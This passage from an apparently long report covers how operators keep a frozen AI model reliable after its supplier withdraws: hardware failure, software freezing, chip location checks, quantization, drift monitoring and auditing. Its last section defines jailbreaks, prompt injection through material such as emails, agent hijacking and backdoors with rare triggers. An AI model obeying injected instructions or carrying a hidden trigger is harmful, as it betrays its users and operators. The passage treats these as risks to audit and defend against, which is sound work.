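Titan's operators had help that an abandoned operator would lack. They reworked the accelerators three times, twice to correct the mechanical assembly and once to correct the circuit boards. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports more than 30,000 accelerators in the records, which suggests that Titan received thousands of replacements. Titan's chips also drew less power than today's, so its survival rates may be too optimistic for a modern system.

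The rate of permanent failure also depends on who can do repairs. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI systems failed each month and that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. Without any repairs, 54 to 78 percent of the hardware would still have been working after a year. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform of about 2,000 accelerators whose engineers used automation to cut the average time to return a faulty server to use from 56 hours to 5. The main remaining delay was waiting for an outside company to service the accelerators.

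Independent workshops can do some repairs. The United States has banned sales of the H100 to China since 2022, but BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reported that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing H100s and other advanced Nvidia chips. One repaired up to 500 chips a month and had 256 servers for testing them, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. Another charged about 10 percent of a chip's original price. China has enough smuggled chips to support these repair businesses, but a country with a few dozen accelerators would probably have to send them abroad for repair.

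| System | Size and length of record | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, in Ostrouchov and colleagues and Goedecke | 18,688 accelerators, six years | Surviving accelerators | More than 95% after three years in the coolest third |
| Llama 3 training, in Tom's Hardware | 16,384 accelerators, 54 days | Interruptions | 148 from accelerators, 72 from their memory |
| Delta, in *Story of Two GPUs* | 206 servers, two and a half years | Errors | One per server about every 67 hours |
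| ByteDance, in Wan and colleagues | 778,135 training jobs, three months | Incidents of all kinds | 264 of about 55,000 were accelerator memory errors or unavailable accelerators |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | Not given | Hardware failures, many needing the vendor | 2 to 5% a month |

### Moving working chips between servers

Suppose an operator has eight servers with eight accelerators each, one copy of its model needs eight accelerators, and 6 percent of the accelerators fail permanently each year. That failure rate is an assumption, but it is within the range seen on Titan. The chance that an accelerator survives five years is 0.94⁵, or 0.734, so about 47 of the 64 would still work.

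If technicians can move accelerators between servers, the 47 that still work are enough for five full copies of the model, with seven left over. If they can't, a server can run the model only if all eight of its original accelerators still work. The chance of this is 0.734⁸, or 8.4 percent, so the expected number of intact servers is 8 × 0.084, or 0.67. Although almost three-quarters of the accelerators still work, there is about an even chance that no server can run the model.

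| Years without replacements | Working accelerators, on average | Full copies if chips can move | Expected intact servers if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 47 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 39 | 4 | 0.15 |

To move chips between servers, an operator needs modules that fit any of them, the right tools, and technicians who can remove and refit a heavy cooler without damage. The servers' firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware, must also accept a module from another machine. The operator can check all of this by swapping two working accelerators before the supplier leaves. Moving chips is less useful with some newer designs. Nvidia's GB200, for example, puts two accelerators and a processor on one board, so a technician may have to discard a working accelerator along with a broken one.

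The calculation also assumes that accelerators fail independently, but on Titan they didn't, because neighbouring chips shared the same warm air. Clustered failures reduce the advantage of pooling. If 17 dead accelerators all sat in three servers, the other five servers would be intact and nobody would have to move anything. A manufacturing defect like those on Titan is worse, because it can disable far more chips than the average rate predicts, including the spares.

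Different serving software can sometimes avoid the need to move chips. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps a model running on a server when up to three of its eight accelerators have failed. Failures normally cause delays when the work no longer divides evenly among the remaining chips. If software splits eight equal pieces of work among seven chips, one chip has to do two while the others wait. The system instead gives each chip one piece and splits the eighth among all seven.

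With such software, about seven of the eight servers in the example would still run a copy of the model after five years, though more slowly. But the model has to fit in the memory of the surviving chips. Five H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 400 gigabytes in total. At two bytes per parameter, that is enough for a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes, but not for one with 400 billion, which takes up 800.

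An operator that wants to keep all eight copies running for five years would need to start with about 87 accelerators, or 11 servers. Unused spares may last longer than accelerators in use, but the operator should test them regularly. Good cooling is cheaper than spare servers. The operator can also limit each accelerator's power, which reduces heat but slows the model.

### Freezing the software

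Serving software must support the model's design, and it relies on mathematical libraries built for a particular version of CUDA. That version requires a minimum driver version, and the driver must support the chip. On many of Nvidia's eight-accelerator servers, the program that manages the links between accelerators must also match the driver's version exactly.

Replacing hardware can therefore force a series of software upgrades. Suppose an operator froze its software in 2024 and later buys servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's libraries support Blackwell only from CUDA 12.8, released in January 2025, so the operator would need a newer driver and libraries, and probably newer serving software. Upgrading can also make old hardware unusable. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100, an accelerator from 2017.

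Operators avoid these problems by freezing the whole set of versions once it works. They store the firmware files and installers with the model and record each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one bit of the file does. Checking the stored copies against their checksums every few months lets operators replace a damaged copy while a good one still exists.

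Freezing also prevents new mistakes. In one month of ByteDance's largest training jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to code written or configured by engineers, and 21 to the underlying hardware and software. Training code changes much more often than serving code, so an operator that only runs a finished model would probably see fewer such errors, but it also has less reason to change its code.

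The main drawback of freezing the software is weaker security, because attackers can use flaws that newer versions have already fixed. The operator therefore has to separate the machines from other networks and closely control what goes in and out.

Outsiders also can't fix some faults. Nvidia doesn't publish the full source code of the driver used on Delta. *Story of Two GPUs* found that the most common error on Delta's H100s had a code that Nvidia's manual doesn't describe in detail. Bugs in Nvidia's firmware can crash a small helper processor on the accelerator, and Amazon Web Services recommends switching this processor off, although doing so reduces speed somewhat. An operator can apply such a workaround without understanding the bug, but somebody has to discover the workaround first.

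An operator could also switch to another company's accelerators. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports that Meta trained tens of models on both AMD and Nvidia chips, and that a standard measure of training error differed by at most 0.3 percent. Meta first had to solve new problems with memory faults and silent errors. It also had the models' code, which an operator with a closed model may not have.

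### Licences, certificates and location checks

Working hardware can stop or slow down because a date has passed or because a computer elsewhere doesn't respond. For example, Nvidia's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one accelerator, slows the accelerator down if it can't obtain a licence. A supplier could also deliver encrypted weights and release the decryption key only after checking the chip online. Such a system might run for months after the supplier withdraws and then fail the first time it is restarted.

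Security certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other, can also expire. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing groups of servers, depends on them. Its standard installation tool issues most of them for one year and renews them whenever the operator upgrades. If the operator freezes its software, the servers may start rejecting each other's messages a year after the last upgrade. Staff can renew these certificates by hand if they know about them, so the operator should list every expiry date before freezing anything.

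Chip location checks come from American efforts to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that the tool was optional when Nvidia first described it. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

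The tracking software estimates an accelerator's position from server data and the time messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. Voltgrid News cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it.

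As of 4 December 2026, American law did not require AI chips to report their location, but Congress was close to changing this through the Chip Security Act. Congressional leaders planned to attach the Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan, and he did so on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another of the bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would make replacements harder to find there.

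The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting whether exported chips had ended up somewhere they weren't allowed (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The department could choose between inspections, declarations by companies, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

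None of these three methods would switch a chip off. Some legislators had proposed remotely disabling chips that were used illegally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

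Accelerators on a disconnected network can't send location signals, and the missing signals might look like a sign of smuggling. Inspectors could visit instead, if the two governments were still cooperating. An operator that failed a location check would probably keep its working chips but might lose access to new ones and to repairs.

### Running a smaller or less precise copy

When too few accelerators remain, an operator can store the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Suppose four weights, each stored in two bytes, are 0.37, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.70. The operator can replace them with the whole numbers 4, −1, 1 and −7 and a note to multiply each by 0.1, which gives 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.7. Each whole number fits into half a byte, so the file shrinks to a little over a quarter of its size.

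A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least ten H100s. At one byte per weight it needs at least five, and at half a byte at least three. The real numbers are higher because the model also needs memory for the requests it is handling.

In the earlier example, suppose a less precise copy needs four accelerators instead of eight. The 47 that survive five years could then run 11 copies instead of five. The operator might not have to move any chips, because on average between seven and eight of the servers would still have at least four working accelerators.

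An operator can convert an open-weight model to a less precise format without outside help. With delivered weights, it can use a less precise version only if the supplier has left the weights readable or provides that version before it withdraws. Older accelerators may lack circuits for fast arithmetic in the smallest formats, so conversion may save memory on them without adding much speed.

Rounding changes every part of the model slightly, and nobody can predict exactly which answers will change. The average score can hide the damage. Suppose the full model answers 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the compressed one answers 895. The compressed model may have lost only five correct answers, or it may have lost 35 and gained 30. If most of those 35 cases are letters in a minority language, the model has become unsuitable for people who write in that language.

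Re-validation therefore has to compare the two copies on each labelled case the operator saved earlier, with extra cases for rare but serious mistakes. It should also include requests the model is supposed to refuse. A smaller model from the same family needs even more testing because it is a different model with its own weights. Some operators could use the small model for routine cases and keep the remaining full copies for difficult ones, but then they also have to test how the system decides which cases are difficult.

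The best time for these tests is before the hardware shortage begins, while the operator still has enough accelerators to run both copies side by side.

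## Detecting when a frozen model stops being reliable

A frozen model doesn't change by itself, as the judge in the Northern District of California accepted about Claude at the Pentagon. Its accuracy can still fall, because accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right, which depends on the cases and on what counts as a right answer as much as on the weights. A street map becomes less accurate in the same way when the city builds new roads.

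Drift is the growing mismatch between a model and the cases it is given. It triggers no error message, because the model returns an answer for unfamiliar cases just as it does for familiar ones.

### How the mismatch develops

Drift has three main causes: new kinds of input, changes in the correct answer to the same input, and opponents who adapt. The imaginary labour ministry's mail-sorting model could be affected by all three.

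If parliament created an allowance for people who look after relatives, letters about it would contain words and forms that were absent from the training data, and the model would still put each letter into one of its 40 old categories. Inputs can also change when the subject matter stays the same. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of laboratory values that shift because of new instruments.

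Engineers trained the early image-recognition models in the Pentagon's Maven system largely on drone video from the Middle East, and the models were less accurate in other regions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, gives the success rate in Afghanistan as 70 percent. In Ukraine, the models couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

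The scores in Ukraine began to recover after the Americans collected satellite pictures of Russian tanks and had the models retrained. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes staff calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand a better algorithm overnight. An operator whose supplier had withdrawn would have the same pictures but no supplier to retrain the model.

The right answer can also change when the input does not. If the ministry moves housing supplements to another office, a letter about them reads the same as it did last year, but its old category now sends it to the wrong place. A new treatment guideline has the same effect in medicine. Such changes are hard to notice from the inputs, but the operator often has advance warning because somebody has to announce the new rule.

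Adaptive opponents look for inputs that the model gets wrong. In 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings of bombers at one of its air bases. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that the tyres make it difficult for many computer vision models to identify the aircraft. She added that if the Americans needed six months to retrain a model, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. A frozen model is more vulnerable, because a trick that works against it once will keep working.

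### Outdated knowledge in language models

Facts change after a language model's training data ends. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a model with a September 2022 training cutoff who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who had left office in January 2023, instead of Josh Shapiro.

The published cutoff date is only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on up-to-date medical guidelines declines gradually, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff. Other subjects show a clearer break. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy at checking claims was 70 percent for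 claims from before 2024 and 49 percent for recent ones. *TiEBe* (2025) found that recall of world events was fairly stable for 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more often to answer questions about those later years. A refusal does less harm than a confident wrong answer, since the user knows to look elsewhere.

An operator can find where its model's knowledge ends by asking it about dated events that nobody could have predicted and finding the month when the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (2025) did this with 1,713 questions based on news reports. The method needs only questions and answers, so it also works when the operator can't inspect the delivered weights.

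The model's confidence is almost useless for spotting outdated facts. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on 3,511 questions and scored each detection method by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen outdated fact higher than a randomly chosen current one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, scored between 0.80 and 0.93. If staff had time to verify a fifth of the answers, they would find 63 percent of the outdated facts using the probe, compared with 45 percent using a measure of the model's uncertainty. But a probe requires access to the model's weights and someone to train it. The experiment also covered only small models with cutoffs no later than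 June 2024.

Access to current data can make up for much of a frozen model's outdated knowledge. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six commercial models on fresh news for 14 days and found an average accuracy of 88 percent, far better than they could have done from training data alone. A model on a disconnected network has only the documents that staff bring in. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages often led models to give older facts even when their training had included newer ones. A ministry that adds new guidance to its document store should therefore remove the guidance it replaces.

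### How fast accuracy has fallen, and where it held

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence from everyday use. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. All four became worse at ranking patients by risk, with AUROC falling by 0.02 to 0.07. The smallest fall, in a model that supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, was within the margin of error.

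The model that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care became less well calibrated before its ranking of patients got much worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk turn out to have the problem. In the first six months, AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks matches reality, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. It later fell to 0.71, which means the differences between predicted risks were too large. Doctors who treat patients above a fixed risk threshold would then treat too many or too few, although the model still ranked patients almost as well as before.

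Kopanitsa found that this decline was more closely associated with missing or late inputs than with changes in the patients. For example, nurses might enter vital signs later than they used to. An operator could therefore cause this kind of drift by reorganising its own work. The single-author study covered four models in one organisation, so other hospitals may see a different pattern.

Models that face opponents have declined much further. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained malware detectors on early Android apps and tested them on later ones, using 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most malicious apps and most of its alarms are correct. Results varied widely from year to year. On the most distant apps, detectors that read the apps' code lost about two-thirds of their F1 score, but their AUROC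 was still around 0.8. Part of the loss may therefore have come from a badly placed threshold between safe and malicious apps, as in the hospital.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested unchanged detectors of AI-generated pictures on about 21,700 images posted on the social network X between 2023 and 2025. The detectors missed a growing share of the AI-generated pictures, while the rate of false alarms on real photographs stayed roughly flat. This kind of failure is especially easy to overlook, because users complain about false alarms but seldom find out about a fake that the detector passed. General-purpose models also declined. Google's Gemma 3, for example, detected 82 percent of the fakes from early 2023 and 62 percent of those from late 2025.

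| Unchanged model | Period | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for intensive care, in Kopanitsa | Validation, then from the seventh month of use | AUROC 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Outcome predicted from scans, in Kopanitsa | The same | AUROC 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Malware detectors that read code, in Kamol and colleagues | Apps from the training period, then the most distant ones | F1 about 90 | About 30 |
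| RINE, a detector of AI-generated pictures, in *The Synthetic Media Shift* | Early 2023 to late 2025 | 75% of fakes detected | 39% |

The supplier's withdrawal may not explain all of a frozen model's decline. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of an unchanged fraud detector fell from 27 to 20 over four successive periods. The best retrained model's score also fell over the same periods, from 30 to 22, evidently because the later frauds were harder for any model to catch.

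Some models hardly decline. *RegimeFormer* (2026) took a frozen model that predicts how changes to a protein affect it, and tested it on laboratory results released after its training data ended. The correlation between its predictions and the results changed by −0.006 on average, indistinguishable from zero, although it rose on some experiments and fell on others. The chemistry of proteins doesn't change from year to year, so a model of it can go out of date only when it is given new kinds of input.

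In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a model that forecasts computer workloads performed fairly steadily on most of 16 time series but suddenly got much worse on a few, in one case between weeks 20 and 25. Drift can also pause. *LAMDA* (2025) found that malware detectors did sharply worse on apps from 2016 and 2017, then partly recovered on those from 2019 to 2022. An operator therefore can't assume that the decline measured in the first year will continue at the same rate.

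How a model was built also affects how quickly it becomes unreliable. In *Moirae* (2026), one malware detector's accuracy fell from 92 percent on apps from 2017 to 62 percent on those from 2021, while a system that runs each app and examines its behaviour stayed between 87 and 92 percent. The comparison may overstate the second system's advantage, since it probably relied on general-purpose models trained after 2021. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared clinical models and found that one trained only on the latest year's records lost 11.5 percent of its performance within two years, whereas one designed to withstand change lost 2.6 percent. A buyer who expects to lose the supplier might reasonably prefer a model whose performance declines slowly to the one that scores highest today.

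*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found some decline in 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this figure isn't an estimate of how many medical tools will decline. Decline is common enough that every operator should check for it, but its speed depends so much on the task that each operator has to measure it on their own system.

### What the old test set can find

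The easiest check is to rerun the model on the labelled cases saved before the withdrawal. If the installation is intact, the score will match the old one apart from small random differences. A clearly lower score points to a damaged file, an unsuitable driver, an altered prompt or a mistake in converting the weights to a less precise format. This check is worth repeating after every repair.

Rerunning a frozen model's original tests can't detect drift, because the test cases are as old as the model. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one collection of real and faked videos, then tested it on another that showed different people and contained fakes made about six months later with newer tools. On test videos from the first collection, the detector was right 98 percent of the time and caught 99 percent of the fakes. On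 the newer collection, those figures fell to 70 percent and 64 percent. Rerunning the first test when the newer videos appeared would still have given 98 percent.

Saved answers can also become outdated. If the ministry has since moved housing supplements to another office, the answer key for its saved cases still lists the old category. A replacement model that follows the new rule would lose marks, and the frozen model would look better because its mistakes match those in the key. Staff should correct the answers before using old cases to compare two models.

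### Testing on fresh cases

To measure drift, an operator has to test the model on a random sample of all the cases it has handled recently, say in the past three months. The sample must include cases that nobody questioned, because a sample of complaints contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

People who know the work then decide the right answer for each case without seeing the model's answer. If they see it first, they tend to agree with it and mark plausible mistakes as correct. Two people should label at least some of the cases independently, so that the operator knows how often its experts disagree.

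The operator compares the result with a baseline, the model's score on a similar random sample from when it was known to work well. The experts who label the cases may have become stricter since then, so it helps to mix about a hundred of the old cases into the new batch. If the experts now label those cases differently, either their standards or the rules have changed, and asking them will usually show which.

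Random variation limits how small a change the test can detect. Suppose the model was right in 95 percent of cases and the operator wants to know if this has fallen to 92 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of labelled cases needed from each period is roughly

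*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 80 percent chance of detection. For a fall from 0.95 to 0.92, the formula gives about 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736)/0.0009, or about 1,060 cases in each period. The size of the fall matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

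| Fall from 95% to | Labelled cases in each period | Work per period at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | About 140 | 12 hours |
| 90% | About 430 | 36 hours |
| 92% | About 1,060 | 88 hours |
| 94% | About 8,160 | 680 hours |

If the operator saved many thousands of labelled cases before the withdrawal, it knows the old accuracy almost exactly and needs only about 480 recent cases to detect a fall to 92 percent. The ministry, with 400 benefit letters a day, could collect 1,060 cases in less than three days, but labelling them would take far longer. An office that handles 20 cases a week would need a year to collect that many, so it could detect only large falls in time to act.

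An overall accuracy figure can't show why accuracy fell. In an invented example, a ministry uses a model to sort letters, nine in ten of which are in the country's main language. The model sorts 96 percent of those correctly and 86 percent of the rest, which are in a minority language, so its overall accuracy is 95 percent. That figure would fall to 92 percent if accuracy on the minority-language letters dropped to 56 percent. It would fall by the same amount if accuracy in each language stayed the same but the minority-language share of the post rose from 10 to 40 percent. In the first case the model has become much less reliable for one group of people, while in the second the ministry is receiving more of the letters that the model has always sorted less accurately.

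Breaking the results down by type of case shows the difference and can require far fewer cases. By the same formula, about 32 minority-language letters from each period would be enough to detect a fall from 86 to 56 percent. The operator should choose the groups in advance, because checking 20 unaffected groups at the 5 percent level would produce one false alarm on average.

For rare outcomes, staff should count missed cases and false alarms separately. Only about 7 percent of the patients assessed by one of Kopanitsa's models developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been about 93 percent accurate despite missing every case.

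Serious but rare failures may not appear in a sample. If a model fails in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. In general, *n* cases without a failure only make failure rates above about 3/*n* unlikely, so an operator that can tolerate one failure in 10,000 would need some 30,000 such cases. A sample of any practical size could miss hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger.

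An operator that runs a test at the 5 percent level every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use statistical process control, a method from factories that sets limits for normal variation and raises an alarm only when a result falls outside them. With 200 labelled cases a month and a normal accuracy of 95 percent, the usual lower limit, three standard deviations below normal, is about 90.4 percent. If the true accuracy dropped to 92 percent, a month's sample would fall below this limit only about one time in five, so the operator should also add up the results of several months.

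Few organisations have described doing any of this. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself. They found few accounts of practical experience elsewhere.

### Cheaper warning signs

Labelling is slow, so operators also watch for signs that need no labels. Staff can use these signs to decide when to draw an extra sample, but any of them can appear when accuracy has not changed, or fail to appear when it falls.

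The most common method compares recent inputs with those from the training period, for example the length of letters, the words in them or the share of empty fields. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large shift in inputs may be harmless or harmful, depending on where the cases lie relative to the model's decision boundary. If the ministry's letters all get a new letterhead, the comparison may raise an alarm even though the model still sorts them as well as before. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a real decline in a phone company's model for predicting which customers would leave. The share of its warnings that were correct fell sharply, and the indicators of changed or missing inputs did not explain why.

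Missing and late data were better warnings in the hospital Kopanitsa studied, where they appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration. They are also the easiest signs to collect, since they require only the system's logs.

Another method is to run two different models on the same cases and count how often they disagree. Kamol and colleagues found that detectors using an app's code, its behaviour and its internal structure agreed less with one another over the years, so rising disagreement can be a sign of drift. But two models trained on data from the same years may make the same mistakes. If Pennsylvania has elected a new governor since then, both would name the old one, and the operator would see perfect agreement. Disagreement also rises when the supplier of a hosted second model updates it, even if the frozen model is no less reliable than before.

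A model's own confidence is the least trustworthy sign of whether it is still reliable. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, on an experimental system that was right about 25 percent of the time while its confidence scores implied 90 percent accuracy. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

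User corrections require no extra work if staff already edit the model's output. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports 8,406 responses from 33 users in Moscow, who disagreed with the model in 20.8 percent of cases. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the users or the model were right. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes informal user feedback as inconsistent and says it may not reveal problems promptly.

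| Sign | False alarm | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs look different | The change doesn't affect the answer | The rule changed and the inputs didn't |
| More missing or late data | The model hardly uses those fields | The data arrive on time but mean something new |
| Two models disagree more | Somebody updated the other model | Both have the same outdated training data |
| Lower confidence | The cases are harder, but the answers are still right | The model is confident and wrong |
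| More user corrections | New staff misunderstand the task | Staff have stopped checking |

### When the right answer comes late or never

Some tests can't be run until outcomes are known. The outcomes Kopanitsa needed took one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. If the diagnostic model had gone wrong at the beginning of March, the hospital might not have had all of that month's outcomes until late May.

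Using the model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If a doctor successfully treats a patient the model flagged, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records, so the model appears less accurate as doctors respond better. Experts can instead use the records made before treatment to judge whether the warning was reasonable, though they may disagree.

In intelligence work, the operator may never learn whether a model's judgments were correct. Suppose a model judges from satellite pictures whether buildings hold weapons. Soldiers will eventually enter some of the buildings, but mostly those the model flagged, so the operator learns about false alarms and hardly anything about the weapons the model missed. Inspecting a few randomly chosen unflagged buildings would be far more informative, if anyone can reach them.

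When the operator cannot confirm what a picture shows, it has to use substitutes. A panel of analysts can judge the same pictures without seeing the model's answers. This measures agreement with experts, so it misses any mistake that the experts share with the model. The operator can also stage scenes with its own vehicles, in the snow or under camouflage nets, so that it knows the correct answer, but these scenes test only the tricks that its staff have thought of.

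The operator should also measure how well people do the same task. According to The Wire China, Maven's developers struggled to work out how accurate their algorithms were, partly because they had no human baseline. A fall in a model's accuracy from 95 to 85 percent matters less if trained analysts reach only 80 percent. Without that figure, the operator can't tell whether falling back to manual work would be an improvement.

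### Staff who stop checking

People tend to stop looking for mistakes when a model is usually right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that one of its best performers, Gemini 3 Flash, got about one question in 22 wrong, and argued that a system that is right 95 percent of the time encourages reliance in a way that one that is right 70 percent of the time does not. Users may come to trust a frozen model while it is accurate and continue to trust it after its accuracy has fallen.

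If staff catch a smaller share of a model's errors as it gets worse, the correction log may not show the drift at all. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and staff catch four-fifths of the errors. They correct 4 percent of all cases and miss mistakes in 1 percent. Two years later the model is wrong in 8 percent of cases, but staff catch only half of the errors. They still correct 4 percent of cases, so the log looks the same, but the share of cases in which mistakes reach the public has risen from 1 percent to 4 percent.

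When a model works without a human reader, even the log is lost. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that would clear healthy-looking X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals normally find errors by auditing discrepancies, and can't do this once radiologists stop reading the X-rays. The paper suggests that radiologists should read a random selection of those the system has called normal. It argues that reports of harm would probably not be enough, because people seldom file them for medical devices.

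An operator can measure the staff's vigilance separately from the model's accuracy. A supervisor adds deliberately miscategorized letters to the queue, counts how many the staff correct, and removes the rest before anybody acts on them. If staff used to catch 80 in 100 and now catch 50, the operator's correction log has become misleading.

Labelling fresh cases helps here too, because staff have to make each decision themselves. If they take much longer than they used to, or disagree with each other more often, the ministry's estimate of how many letters they could handle by hand is probably out of date.

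## Finding and containing flaws the supplier would have fixed

A frozen model can do well on every accuracy test and still have a flaw that an attacker could use, because those tests use ordinary cases rather than the unusual ones an attacker would pick. After the supplier withdraws, the operator has to find such flaws itself or hire an auditor, and then limit the harm from those it can't fix.

### What an auditor can and can't see

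An auditor who has only the model's outputs can measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it behaves differently in another language, but cannot try every input. Suppose one particular sequence of three words, from a vocabulary of 50,000, changes the model's behaviour. There are 125 trillion possible three-word sequences, and an auditor who tested a thousand a second would need about 4,000 years to test them all.

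An auditor who has the weights can also record the model's internal calculations, scan the weights for unusual patterns and compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Someone then has to work out what any unusual pattern means. If the supplier encrypted the weights, the auditor can only question the model and examine its answers.

Training records show which documents went into the model, who wrote the examples for fine-tuning and which faults the supplier already knew about. An auditor can use them to trace a known fault to its source or to look for data from a questionable contractor. The records don't show what the model learned from the data, or whether someone altered the weights after training. A supplier that leaves on good terms may refuse to hand over the data but agree to share its list of known faults, which would save an auditor a lot of searching.

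### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model does something its supplier trained it to refuse. The attacker is the person using the model, so jailbreaks matter most where strangers can use it.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The user may have no part in the attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending messages or running programs.

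A backdoor is behaviour that a rare trigger sets off in a model that otherwise acts normally. An attacker may have planted it, although Microsoft points out that an innocent mistake in modifying a model can have a similar effect. The trigger is often a phrase, but it can also be fine-tuning, according to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). An operator who fine-tunes a model to repair it could therefore set off such a backdoor.

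### What government testers found in Chinese models

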